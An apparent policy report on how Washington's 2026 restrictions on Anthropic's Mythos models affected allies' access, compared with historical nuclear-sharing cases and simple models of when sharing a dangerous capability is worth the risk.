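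No scheme for deciding which countries get access has been made public. Britain asked for its own exemption from the ban, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* said it had "zero chance" of getting one. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for particular allies, and they lifted it for everyone on June 30. Lutnick's letter of June 26 still used the phrase "trusted partners", but for American organisations. DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them.

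This was harsher on Britain than some forecasts had been. Just before the directive, *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the coming years, had described Washington ranking countries by alliance. It put most European countries in the second group and Britain in the top one because of its Five Eyes membership (New Statesman, 2026), but in June that membership made no difference.

Two days before NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were clamouring for access to frontier AI but that the official agenda would barely mention it. NATO takes decisions by consensus, but it had no say in who could use an American company's model. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, but in the summer of 2026 they also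 needed permission from Washington.

### What the Five Countries promised

Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on August 25 and 26, 2026. In their communiqué (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity. They gave no date and did not specify who would get access to which models or what would happen if the United States objected.

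The ministers promised even less on deciding which models are dangerous. They only "discussed" the characteristics that might call for extra government scrutiny, and announced no agreed list or threshold. They also exchanged lessons from national exercises simulating an AI crisis. Such comparisons are useful, but each government remained free to decide that a model was too dangerous to share.

Who signed may have mattered as much as the wording. In Washington, the Commerce Department controls exports and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request about AISI, and neither is an interior ministry. Six days after the Sydney meeting, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's testers.

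### The order in which allies got Mythos

News reports from April to September 2026 give this order.

| Date | Who had access | Who was waiting |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations, most of those named being American, and testers from a few governments, including Britain's | Most European cyber agencies |
| June 2 | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to organisations in more than 15 countries | Large British banks |
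| June 12 | Some early users keep Mythos Preview; everyone loses Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| June 26 | More than 100 American organisations regain Mythos 5 | Most foreign partners |
| After June 30 | Anthropic begins giving Mythos 5 to organisations abroad | Large British banks |
| September 1 | Approved partners get Mythos 5.1 | AISI and ENISA |
| September 10 | ENISA begins testing Mythos 5 | AISI and ENISA, for Mythos 5.1 |

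British government testers got access to Anthropic's Mythos models before nearly all other foreigners. AISI tested Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could use it, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about Mythos in April, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, in The Decoder, adds that even the German agency could not test the model. Being American did not guarantee access either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that CISA, America's civilian cyber-defence agency, also lacked access that month.

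British banks did much worse. In mid-April Anthropic's head for northern Europe promised them access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Next Web later wrote that British financial institutions had received access. But six weeks after Mythos first caused concern, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said they were still waiting. He believed that Anthropic was willing to provide access and that the hold-up was political, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says* (2026).

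Bailey was in a good position to know, since the Bank supervises them. A British government adviser later gave a likely explanation for the conflicting accounts. In a report carried by Euronext, the adviser said that very few banks in Britain had access and most of those were the British operations of American lenders.

Banks in some other countries may therefore have come first, but the evidence is thin. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries in the June expansion: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain is missing, perhaps because some British organisations already had access, though another summary of the same report includes all the Five Eyes countries. Anthropic had chosen organisations in much the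 same countries as the Biden administration, since all those listed except Switzerland and India had been in the top tier of the diffusion rule.

Anthropic required each new organisation on the list to meet its security requirements before giving it the model, and the directive arrived only ten days after the announcement. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technology company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access. ENISA then waited almost three months to start testing Mythos 5.

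Mythos 5.1 was the first model in the series that AISI did not get, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that ENISA did not have the model either, so Britain had lost its lead over the EU but had not fallen behind it.

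Allies waiting for Mythos could also turn to another supplier. OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber to British and Japanese banks, and Japan accepted, according to Cyber Daily. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the EU already had two newer OpenAI models by the time ENISA received Mythos 5. One company's ranking of allies therefore matters less when its competitors rank the same countries differently, though a directive from Washington can bind all the American suppliers at once.

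### An ally under attack with weak security

Ukraine needs a model that finds software flaws more than almost any other American partner does. Russian hackers cut off electricity to parts of the country in 2015 and 2016. In 2023 they wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, its largest mobile operator, after spending months inside it. An intruder like that could also steal a login for an American model or read a list of unfixed flaws. Either would then go to Russia, the country most likely to use it against Ukraine.

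Refusing to help Ukraine also endangers other countries, because a flaw in one ally's software can let attackers into other countries' networks. In 2017 Russian hackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, and did about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate.

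The supplier can choose forms of help that would give an intruder little. It can offer hosted access from a few well-guarded computers and cut it off at the first sign of misuse. It can also scan Ukrainian code itself and report each flaw with a fix. An attacker could still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, so Ukraine would need to install the fix quickly.

Another option is to send a team to run the model. In December 2021 US Cyber Command sent a team to search Ukrainian networks for Russian intruders alongside local staff. A similar team could run Mythos without giving Ukraine an account. This would be slow, and Ukraine would have to show foreigners its weakest points, but a Russian spy in a ministry could not easily steal the model's login.

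An ally that needs help can still lose it. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, even though Ukraine was no safer from attack and its agencies were no worse at keeping secrets.

### An ally whose government changes

A new government may want different things from a capability that its predecessor obtained, as New Zealand's 1984 election showed. The supplier can respond by lowering the ally's tier, but it may misjudge the change. President François Mitterrand brought four Communists into the French cabinet in June 1981, which alarmed Washington. The next month he told President Reagan that France had a source inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The source's documents showed in detail how the Soviet Union was stealing Western technology. If Washington had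 immediately treated France as hostile, it might have received this intelligence much later or not at all.

Keir Starmer attended the Evian summit as Britain's prime minister in June 2026, but Andy Burnham had replaced him by October. There is no public evidence that the change affected Britain's access to American models. But a new leader, even a friendly one, can widen the group of countries that may learn a partner's secrets. Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026) reports that Burnham signalled openness to Germany joining the fighter-aircraft programme that Britain shares with Italy and Japan. Berlin agreed only to explore the idea. Each existing partner in such a programme has to consider whether it trusts the new one.

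Hosted access suits an ally with uncertain politics better than weights do, because the supplier can see what a new government does before deciding whether to withdraw access. The supplier and ally can also agree beforehand on what would trigger a review and how much notice the supplier must give. Without such terms, the ally carries most of the risk, because the supplier's government can change too. The diffusion rule lasted less than four months after the Biden administration ended. The Australian Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* stresses that a foreign government can withdraw access on a whim and that the ally has no recourse.

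### Security or political favour

Good security has seldom been enough to put an ally in the top tier or keep it there. New Zealand lost access to American intelligence without having leaked any. Nobody had publicly accused AISI of a leak when the White House asked companies to withhold their models from it. The June directive excluded even the foreign defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted.

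A supplier has good reason to make a political judgement about what an ally will do with a dangerous capability, because strong security does not settle that question. Turkey's government could have guarded its F-35s perfectly and still exposed them to a Russian radar. But officials can use the same argument to protect American companies or to put pressure on a government in a trade dispute, and an ally that cannot see their criteria cannot tell what their real reason is.

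This uncertainty also hurts Washington, which wants allies to buy American AI. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) argues that the directive undercut that aim at a time when many countries already wanted more control over the technology they use.

Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing partners were more closely tied to security and exposure. But nobody outside the company can compare the organisations it accepted with those it turned down, and organisations it already knew had an obvious advantage.

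Publishing the conditions for each tier can lead allies to improve their security. Australia reformed its security service after 1948 and tightened its export law in 2024, and both times it knew roughly what the Americans wanted. An ally that wanted access to Mythos in June 2026 had no comparable list of things to fix. Downing Street spent the days after the directive lobbying Washington, which was sensible because the ban made no allowance for good security.

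## How sharing and refusal change partners' own programmes

If a government refuses to share a dangerous capability, its partner may build its own. Sharing may make the partner's own programme unnecessary, but the partner may also learn from it how to run one. The outcome depends on what the government shares and how far the partner trusts it to keep sharing.

### A formula for building or relying

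Let V be the value to the partner of having its own capability, and C the cost of building it plus any political damage from doing so. Without sharing, the partner builds its own if V is greater than C.

Sharing gives the partner a substitute worth S, which it can rely on with probability r. It may also give the partner know-how that cuts the cost of building by k. Building is then worth V − (C − k) to the partner, and relying on the supplier is worth rS, so the partner builds if:

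V > C − k + rS

Sharing raises the bar for building by rS and lowers it by k. It therefore discourages building only when rS is greater than k.

Suppose V is 130 and C is 110, so the partner would build if the supplier offered nothing. The supplier then offers hosted access with S at 60 and k at 5. If the partner thinks r is 90%, the threshold V must exceed rises to 110 − 5 + (0.9 × 60) = 159, and the partner relies on the supplier. If a sudden shutdown lowers the partner's estimate of r to 40%, the threshold falls to 129 and the partner builds.

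A weaker partner, with V at 100, would not have built alone. But if the supplier teaches it training methods that cut the cost by 30 and are worth only 10 without a model to use them on, the bar for building falls to 90 and this partner builds too.

| What the ally receives | How reliable it is | Know-how it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Doubtful, because the supplier can end it in an evening | Low, apart from distillation |
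| A copy of the weights | High for that version, but newer models soon overtake it | Moderate, because engineers can study and retrain it |
| Test results and warnings | High, because the ally has already read them | Low, though they may raise V by showing what a model can do |
| Training techniques | High, because the ally cannot unlearn them | High |

The formula treats building and relying as alternatives, but a partner can rent one model while it develops another, or start a small programme as insurance. The formula still helps show what happens when a supplier teaches a partner and then cuts it off. The partner keeps the know-how but loses the substitute for its own model, so the threshold for building one falls to C − k, lower than if the supplier had never shared anything.

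According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from 1958 to 1960, and trained Chinese technicians. Moscow then withdrew its experts. It had already refused to send a sample weapon in June 1959, and China named its bomb project 596 after that month. China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

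The United States had treated Britain similarly. President Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1, 1946. It restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, and it made no exception for allies. The maximum penalty for passing on such information to harm the United States was death. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew. Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the wartime agreement.

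By then British scientists had already worked at Los Alamos, and Congress could not take back what they had learned. Britain also had no American promise of defence, because NATO did not exist until 1949. On January 8, 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. A few months earlier, he had said that he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it and that he never wanted another foreign secretary to be talked to as the Americans had talked to him.

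The act was only one reason Britain built its own bomb. Attlee's ministers had approved a plutonium-producing reactor in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the act. Britain wanted a bomb for its own security and standing, and would probably have gone some way towards one in any case. But it might have accepted a substitute, since in 1949 the two governments discussed an arrangement in which the United States would make most of the bombs and Britain would receive some of them. The arrest of Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 helped end those talks. Britain tested its own bomb off Western Australia on October 3, 1952.

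Churchill's cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and British scientists had their first full success in November 1957. President Eisenhower had already promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that October that he would ask Congress to change the law. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, earlier that month, which frightened American officials into wanting more from their allies. The hydrogen bomb therefore does not alone explain the change in the law, but it helped Britain meet the "substantial progress" condition that Congress then set.

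The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 allowed the United States and Britain to exchange information on weapon design, defence planning, military reactors and the training of forces. The United States also sold Britain a complete reactor for its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. A 1959 amendment allowed the two countries to exchange materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Over the next two decades, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium. Neither country could pass what it received to a third without permission. The two governments made the agreement permanent in 2024.

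Once Britain could rely on American help, it developed less of its own weaponry. It adapted an American warhead design for its next hydrogen bomb. In April 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile. Late in 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results, which left Britain with nothing to replace its ageing bombers. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December, and Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The first British submarine to carry it went on patrol in 1968.

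Britain has depended on American missiles ever since. It builds its own submarines and warheads, but takes its Trident missiles from a pool in Georgia that it shares with the US Navy. A prime minister can launch them without American permission. In 2014 a cross-party British commission estimated that the force would last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all help. That would leave Britain time for diplomacy, which the foreign users of Mythos 5 did not have.

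Congress refused to help Britain until Britain had built the bomb, and then helped it generously. Another ally that expects the same treatment should add the value of later sharing to V, which makes it more likely to build.

### France builds anyway

France had good physicists and some wartime knowledge from Montreal, but it never had a mission at Los Alamos, and Washington refused to help it make a bomb. The French government approved secret preparatory work in December 1954. The Suez crisis of 1956 strengthened the case for a French bomb. The United States forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt by putting pressure on the pound and refusing support. France concluded that it could not count on Washington in a crisis, while Britain decided that it had to stay close to the United States.

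In April 1958, French Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a nuclear test. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power that June, continued them, and France tested a bomb in Algeria on February 13, 1960. De Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris. He also wanted the bomb largely for the independence it would give France, so a weapon that depended on American consent was a poor substitute. In January 1963, he rejected Kennedy's offer of Polaris missiles on terms like Britain's.

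American refusal to help slowed the French bomb programme and made it more expensive, but did not stop it. France already had hydrogen bombs by the time American officials began offering negative guidance in the 1970s, so the help could no longer influence its decision to build.

American refusals also helped prompt France to build its own computer industry. In the mid-1960s American officials held up exports of powerful computers that France's atomic agency wanted for weapons work. De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in 1966, partly because of the embargo and partly because General Electric, an American company, had taken over Bull, the leading French computer maker. The new national champion, CII, never caught up with IBM, and France merged it with an American-linked firm in 1976. Refusal can therefore push a partner into an expensive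 programme that still fails to match the supplier.

### Guarantees and pressure

West Germany had the industry to build a bomb and bordered an obvious enemy. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, as part of the deal that brought the country into NATO. He began to doubt American protection in 1956, when newspapers reported that the Pentagon was considering large troop cuts. In 1957 and 1958 his government made secret agreements with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together. De Gaulle ended the project when he took power because he wanted a French bomb but not a German one.

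Washington then worked to make its protection more believable. It kept a large army in West Germany, gave German forces aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, and from the late 1960s gave Bonn a place in NATO's nuclear planning. It also pressed Bonn to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Bonn did in 1969. A German bomb would have alarmed the Soviet Union, which made building one politically very risky.

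South Korea's case shows how quickly a partner may start building its own weapons when an ally's security guarantee weakens. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Seoul arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials threatened to damage the whole relationship, including the supply of civilian reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The United States succeeded partly because South Korea still depended on it for much else.

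Washington supplied these two countries with a substitute and also threatened to punish them if they built their own. Both make building less attractive, so it is hard to tell from these cases how well a guarantee would have worked without the threats.

### Canada changes its mind

Canada had uranium, reactors and wartime experience, and could have built a bomb sooner than most countries. It never tried, because the United States would defend North America in its own interest. Instead it agreed to use American weapons. *Understanding Reneging* (Majnemer, 2021) traces the agreement through archival records. The warheads would stay in American custody until an emergency, when Canadian crews would take them over. At its peak the agreement covered roughly 250 to 450 warheads, for Canadian forces in Germany and for air defence at home.

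Prime Minister John Diefenbaker made the commitment in the late 1950s and bought the missiles and aircraft. Fearing a public backlash, he then put off signing the agreement to bring in the warheads. By the end of October 1962 he would accept them only if none stayed on Canadian soil in peacetime. In January 1963 the opposition leader, Lester Pearson, dropped his long-standing objection to them. Diefenbaker's government fell, Pearson narrowly won the election, and Canada took the weapons that year.

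Pierre Trudeau reversed the policy after 1968. He announced that Canada would give up its nuclear role in NATO by 1972, and he halved its forces in Europe. In a July 1969 poll, 64.4% of Canadians approved of the cuts. The last nuclear air-defence weapons stayed in Canada until 1984. Majnemer attributes the difference between the two leaders to their supporters. For most of the dispute, Diefenbaker depended on people who opposed nuclear weapons but valued the alliance, so the allies could put pressure on them. Trudeau had nationalist support and could credibly threaten to leave the alliance.

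Canada didn't build a bomb after it gave up the American warheads it hosted, because American protection never depended on its having them. So a partner can leave a sharing arrangement for domestic political reasons without starting its own programme. But the supplier can't assume that an ally with no other protection would hold back too.

Majnemer also cites a study by Leeds, Long and Mitchell that found allies keep about 75% of their commitments. The study covers military alliances, so the figure is at best a rough starting point for r in an AI agreement. It also doesn't show how widely reliability varies between allies and from one government to the next.

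### Three statistical answers

Political scientists have tested across many countries whether nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. Kroenig studied "sensitive assistance", which he defines as help with weapon design, large amounts of bomb fuel, or plants that can make such fuel. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one entry per country per year, 5,901 in all. Nine countries got the bomb in that period, and three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance beforehand.

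He used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will get it at a given moment. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised this risk by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. When he compared recipients with similar countries that had received no help, it was more than 1,200%. Removing any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change the main finding.

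All these estimates depend on the very few countries that acquired a bomb. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28 times for the first estimate and 1.1 to 17 times for the second. The fall from 711% to 338% suggests that the larger estimate partly reflects which countries seek help. A country determined to have a bomb looks harder for a supplier, and matching it with a country of similar wealth and alliances doesn't fully correct for that.

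In the same model's rough test of substitutes, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state reduced the risk by about 83%. This result was only weakly significant, and the effect was smaller and not significant among the 18 countries with programmes. France began helping Japan with a plutonium plant in 1971, but Japan stayed under American protection and did not build a bomb.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they faced a security threat. This was true even when the help was training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he cites Iran, which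 used fuel from its Tehran research reactor in secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992. The United States had supplied that reactor in the 1960s, when Iran was an ally.

Kroenig was one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is the most detailed later challenge. Miller counted only countries with a power reactor running or under construction, and measured how often they started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000.

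| Countries in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year |
|---|---|
| With a reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |
| Without either | 0.20% |
| With a reactor running | 0.17% |
| Without a reactor running | 0.25% |

The first comparison seems to support Fuhrmann, but Miller's 0.51% represents only four weapons programmes in 780 observations. One of the four was Iran's, which began while war had stopped work on its reactor. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller found that an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, but the effect was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of nine versions of the test, the results suggested that energy programmes made weapons less likely, though none was significant.

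He also checked which weapons programmes succeeded. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes got the bomb (44%), against three of the eight without (38%). If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the rates become 50% and about 29%, so the size of the gap depends on how one country is classified.

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make bombs easier to build but also create political obstacles to building them. Foreign suppliers and inspectors can see what a country is doing. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The United States deliberately used this dependence, and from 1978 required customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

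These obstacles may be weakening. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a report from CNAS and another Washington think tank, predicts that sanctions will lose some of their force as countries find ways round them and American financial power declines.

### What the disagreement turns on

The three scholars disagree partly because they measured different things. Kroenig counted help that contributes directly to making a bomb, Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, and Miller counted reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves them out of his energy group, although their scientists may still have learned something. Starting and finishing a weapons programme are also different outcomes, since the first depends largely on wanting a bomb and the second depends more on being able to make one.

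The harder dispute is whether civilian nuclear agreements cause weapons programmes. A government that wants a bomb may sign a civilian agreement to get closer to one. The agreement would then come before the weapons programme without being the reason for it. Fuhrmann's finding for countries under threat fits either explanation, because a threat makes a government want both the bomb and the help. Better statistics can't easily separate the two explanations, because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb.

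The formula helps reconcile these findings. A plant for extracting plutonium has a large k and is no substitute for a bomb, so the large effect Kroenig found is expected. A power station has a smaller k and makes its owner dependent on the supplier, so its net effect could well be close to zero.

AI training methods resemble the plutonium plant, and hosted access to a model resembles the power station with imported fuel. A ministry that runs its services on an American model has something to lose if it angers Washington. But a hosted model stops when its supplier switches it off, while a reactor can keep running on the fuel it already has. Hosted access therefore gives the supplier more power over its partner than fuel supply does, and the partner more reason to look for an alternative.

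### Allied governments after the June directive

The June 2026 directive gave every foreign customer a reason to lower its estimate of r. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products "with little warning". Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that Washington now has the legal means and the political will to give allies less than Americans get.

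The first official responses were mostly requests for better access. When the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Axios reports that an EU delegation was also in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. But Regnier said European legislation "is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls so that they all applied similar standards.

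Using OpenAI as a second supplier gives the EU limited protection, because Washington could shut off both suppliers at once. If two suppliers each fail independently 10% of the time, at least one is available 99% of the time. Adding a 5% chance that Washington shuts off both lowers that figure to about 94%, and a third American supplier would hardly improve it.

Other responses aimed to reduce dependence on the United States. Three days after the directive, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) that allies were speeding up their plans for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI they use. In July, Saran argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) that Britain could not rely on allies and should fix its funding for start-ups and build more of the technology itself.

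Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had taken a similar position before the cut-off. At Davos he urged democracies to cooperate so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* quoted the remark in support of a partnership between Britain and Canada. In September, McElroy's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) attributed Carney's visit to Europe that month to the search for a workaround.

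Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that several together could keep some control over their technology. Pooling resources would cut each country's costs but make it depend on partners who could leave, as de Gaulle did in 1958.

### Which spending came first

A plan is evidence that the cut-off changed a partner's programme only if the money is new, the government committed it after June 12, and officials gave the cut-off as a reason. The best-known public programmes don't qualify, because governments had already committed the money by that date.

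| Plan | Announced | Connection to the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, about £1.1 billion | 2024 | None |
| The EU's €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres | February 2025 | None |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, up to £500 million | June 2025 | None |
| South Korea's choice of five teams to build national models | August 2025 | None |
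| Australia's Office of AI and mandatory AI standards | July 2026 | Came afterwards, with no clear link |
| The proposal for Australian "managed dependence" | August 2026 | Cites the directive, but is not government policy |

The earlier plans had other causes, including worries about jobs, local languages and American power in general. Governments may have sped up or expanded some of them after June. But a minister who was already planning a data centre has an incentive to cite the directive when defending its budget, so a speech about sovereignty is weak evidence that the directive caused the spending.

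No large programme is clearly traceable to the directive, but that is also only weak evidence that it had no effect. Governments need time to pass budgets, and Washington lifted the controls within three weeks. Attlee's decision came five months after the McMahon Act, and Britain kept it secret for more than a year.

Much of the new computing capacity also does little to make Australia more independent. Merchant reports that companies' commitments to data centres in Australia could exceed A$100 billion. American cloud firms account for most of the investment and would control the chips and services inside. Australia's planned A$2 billion cloud for top-secret work will run on AWS, and no alternative is ready at that level of secrecy. Even an Australian-owned centre would depend on American-designed chips.

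### Chinese open-weight models

An ally can also download a Chinese model whose weights are public. Nobody can withdraw a copy the ally already holds, so r is close to one for that version. The ally's engineers can retrain it too, which makes it a cheap starting point for a national model. If American restrictions push allies towards these models, the United States loses them as customers and loses its ability to see what they do.

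Some countries had begun to do this before the cut-off. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had built earlier versions on American models. Singapore is a close American partner, though not a treaty ally, and it had access to American models when it switched. Cost and Qwen's skill with Asian languages are more likely reasons for the switch than fear of a shutdown.

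There is little public evidence that allied governments moved sensitive work to Chinese models after June. Merchant rules them out for Australia's national security and the most important parts of its economy. Australia had already banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. Running a downloaded copy of a Chinese model on Australian computers would avoid sending data to China, but inspectors still could not rule out a hidden trigger in the model's weights.

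Merchant adds that open models trail the frontier and that their makers may stop releasing them. The ally would then keep its old copy but fall further behind. Chinese models therefore work better as a backup for ordinary tasks than as a replacement for Mythos in finding flaws that no other model can find.

### Managed dependence

Merchant argues that Australia can't afford to build frontier models and should make its reliance on the United States safer. She cites an estimate that developing them would cost about US$500 billion. That is far more than the hundreds of millions usually quoted for one leading model, presumably because it covers what a country would need to catch up and keep pace. The most detailed Australian plan for national "AI factories" would cost up to A$5 billion over five years, less than 1% of the estimate. She says Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are still falling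 further behind despite heavy investment.

Her alternative has two aims. Australia should get the same models that Americans can use at home, without restrictions, and should have reliable American-run computing on its own soil for sensitive work. She would seek these terms in three sets of negotiations:

- With the US government, Australia would seek a technology agreement that exempts it from export controls on frontier models, as AUKUS does for much defence equipment.
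- With AI companies, it would seek prompt access to new models, including on classified networks, and fair treatment for Australian customers.
- With cloud companies, it would offer land, energy and planning approval in return for promises on capacity, price and continued service.

To get such terms, Australia would make itself more useful. Merchant suggests that it refine more gallium, a chipmaking metal of which China produces 98%, host the data centres where American companies train their models, and specialise in national-security tests. A narrow specialism makes sense because Australia's AI safety institute has only about A$7.5 million a year, against the equivalent of A$132 million for Britain's.

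She does not want Australia to threaten to withhold any of this. She thinks a close ally gains influence by being indispensable and trusted, and that a threat would destroy the trust. The Skybolt case partly supports her. Kennedy replaced the missile largely because abandoning Britain would have damaged the alliance. Turkey is a counterexample, because Washington removed it from the F-35 programme even though it made parts for the aircraft.

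Britain's experience in 2026 is a closer test. It already had understandings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a technology agreement with the United States, though Merchant notes that Washington had suspended that agreement over unrelated trade issues. A month after she published, the White House asked two of those companies to keep new models from British testers. The White House dropped the request within weeks. Britain's usefulness may have helped it recover access, but its agreements did not prevent the interruption.

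Hosting training would also create a new risk for the United States, because the finished weights would exist in Australia before anyone had fully tested the model. American staff could run the site and keep Australian engineers away from the methods, which would keep k low but would not rule out theft.

Merchant sees little use for a weaker national model as a fallback. She argues that importing is cheaper while Australia has access to frontier models, and that a national model would be too far behind to replace them if it lost that access. RUSI's commentators think that models near the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, including in factories and hospitals. If they are right, an ally could protect most of its economy with a modest programme that runs and adapts open models. It would still need access to American models for the few tasks where being months behind could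 be dangerous, such as defending its networks against the newest attacks.

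## How long a secret lasts, and when sharing is worth the risk

A leaked capability helps an adversary only until the adversary would have had it anyway. If an adversary steals a model in March and would have built its own in May, the theft gains it two months. The risk of sharing a secret with an ally therefore depends on how long the adversary would otherwise have gone without the capability, as well as on the chance of a leak.

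### The expected cost of a leak

Let T be the lead time in months and m the chance that sharing causes a leak in any given month. A group of 120 people with a leak rate of one in a thousand per year, for example, has an m of 0.01. A leak after t months gives the adversary the capability T − t months early. Averaging over every time at which a leak could happen, and over the chance that none does, gives the expected number of months for which the adversary holds the capability early:

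E = T − (1 − exp(−mT))/m

When mT is small, E is roughly mT²/2, because the chance of a leak during the lead is about mT and the average leak comes halfway through, which leaves the adversary T/2 months. Doubling the lead doubles both the chance of a leak and the months left after it, so E roughly quadruples.

The benefit to allies grows more slowly. Suppose sharing is worth b to them each month until the lead ends, when they could get the capability elsewhere, for a total of bT. If an adversary does harm h in each month of early possession, sharing is worthwhile when bT exceeds hE, or equivalently when b/h exceeds E/T. The table uses m = 0.01.

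| Lead time | Expected months of early possession | Monthly benefit needed, as a share of monthly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| 6 months | 0.18 | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 5.8% |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 11% |
| 5 years | 14.9 | 25% |

A five-year lead lasts ten times as long as a six-month lead, but the expected loss from sharing it is about 84 times higher, so the case for sharing is stronger when the lead is short. Even if m rises to 0.05, the benefit needed to justify sharing a six-month secret is only 14% of the harm. Telling a careless ally a short-lived secret can therefore be safer than telling a careful ally a long-lived one.

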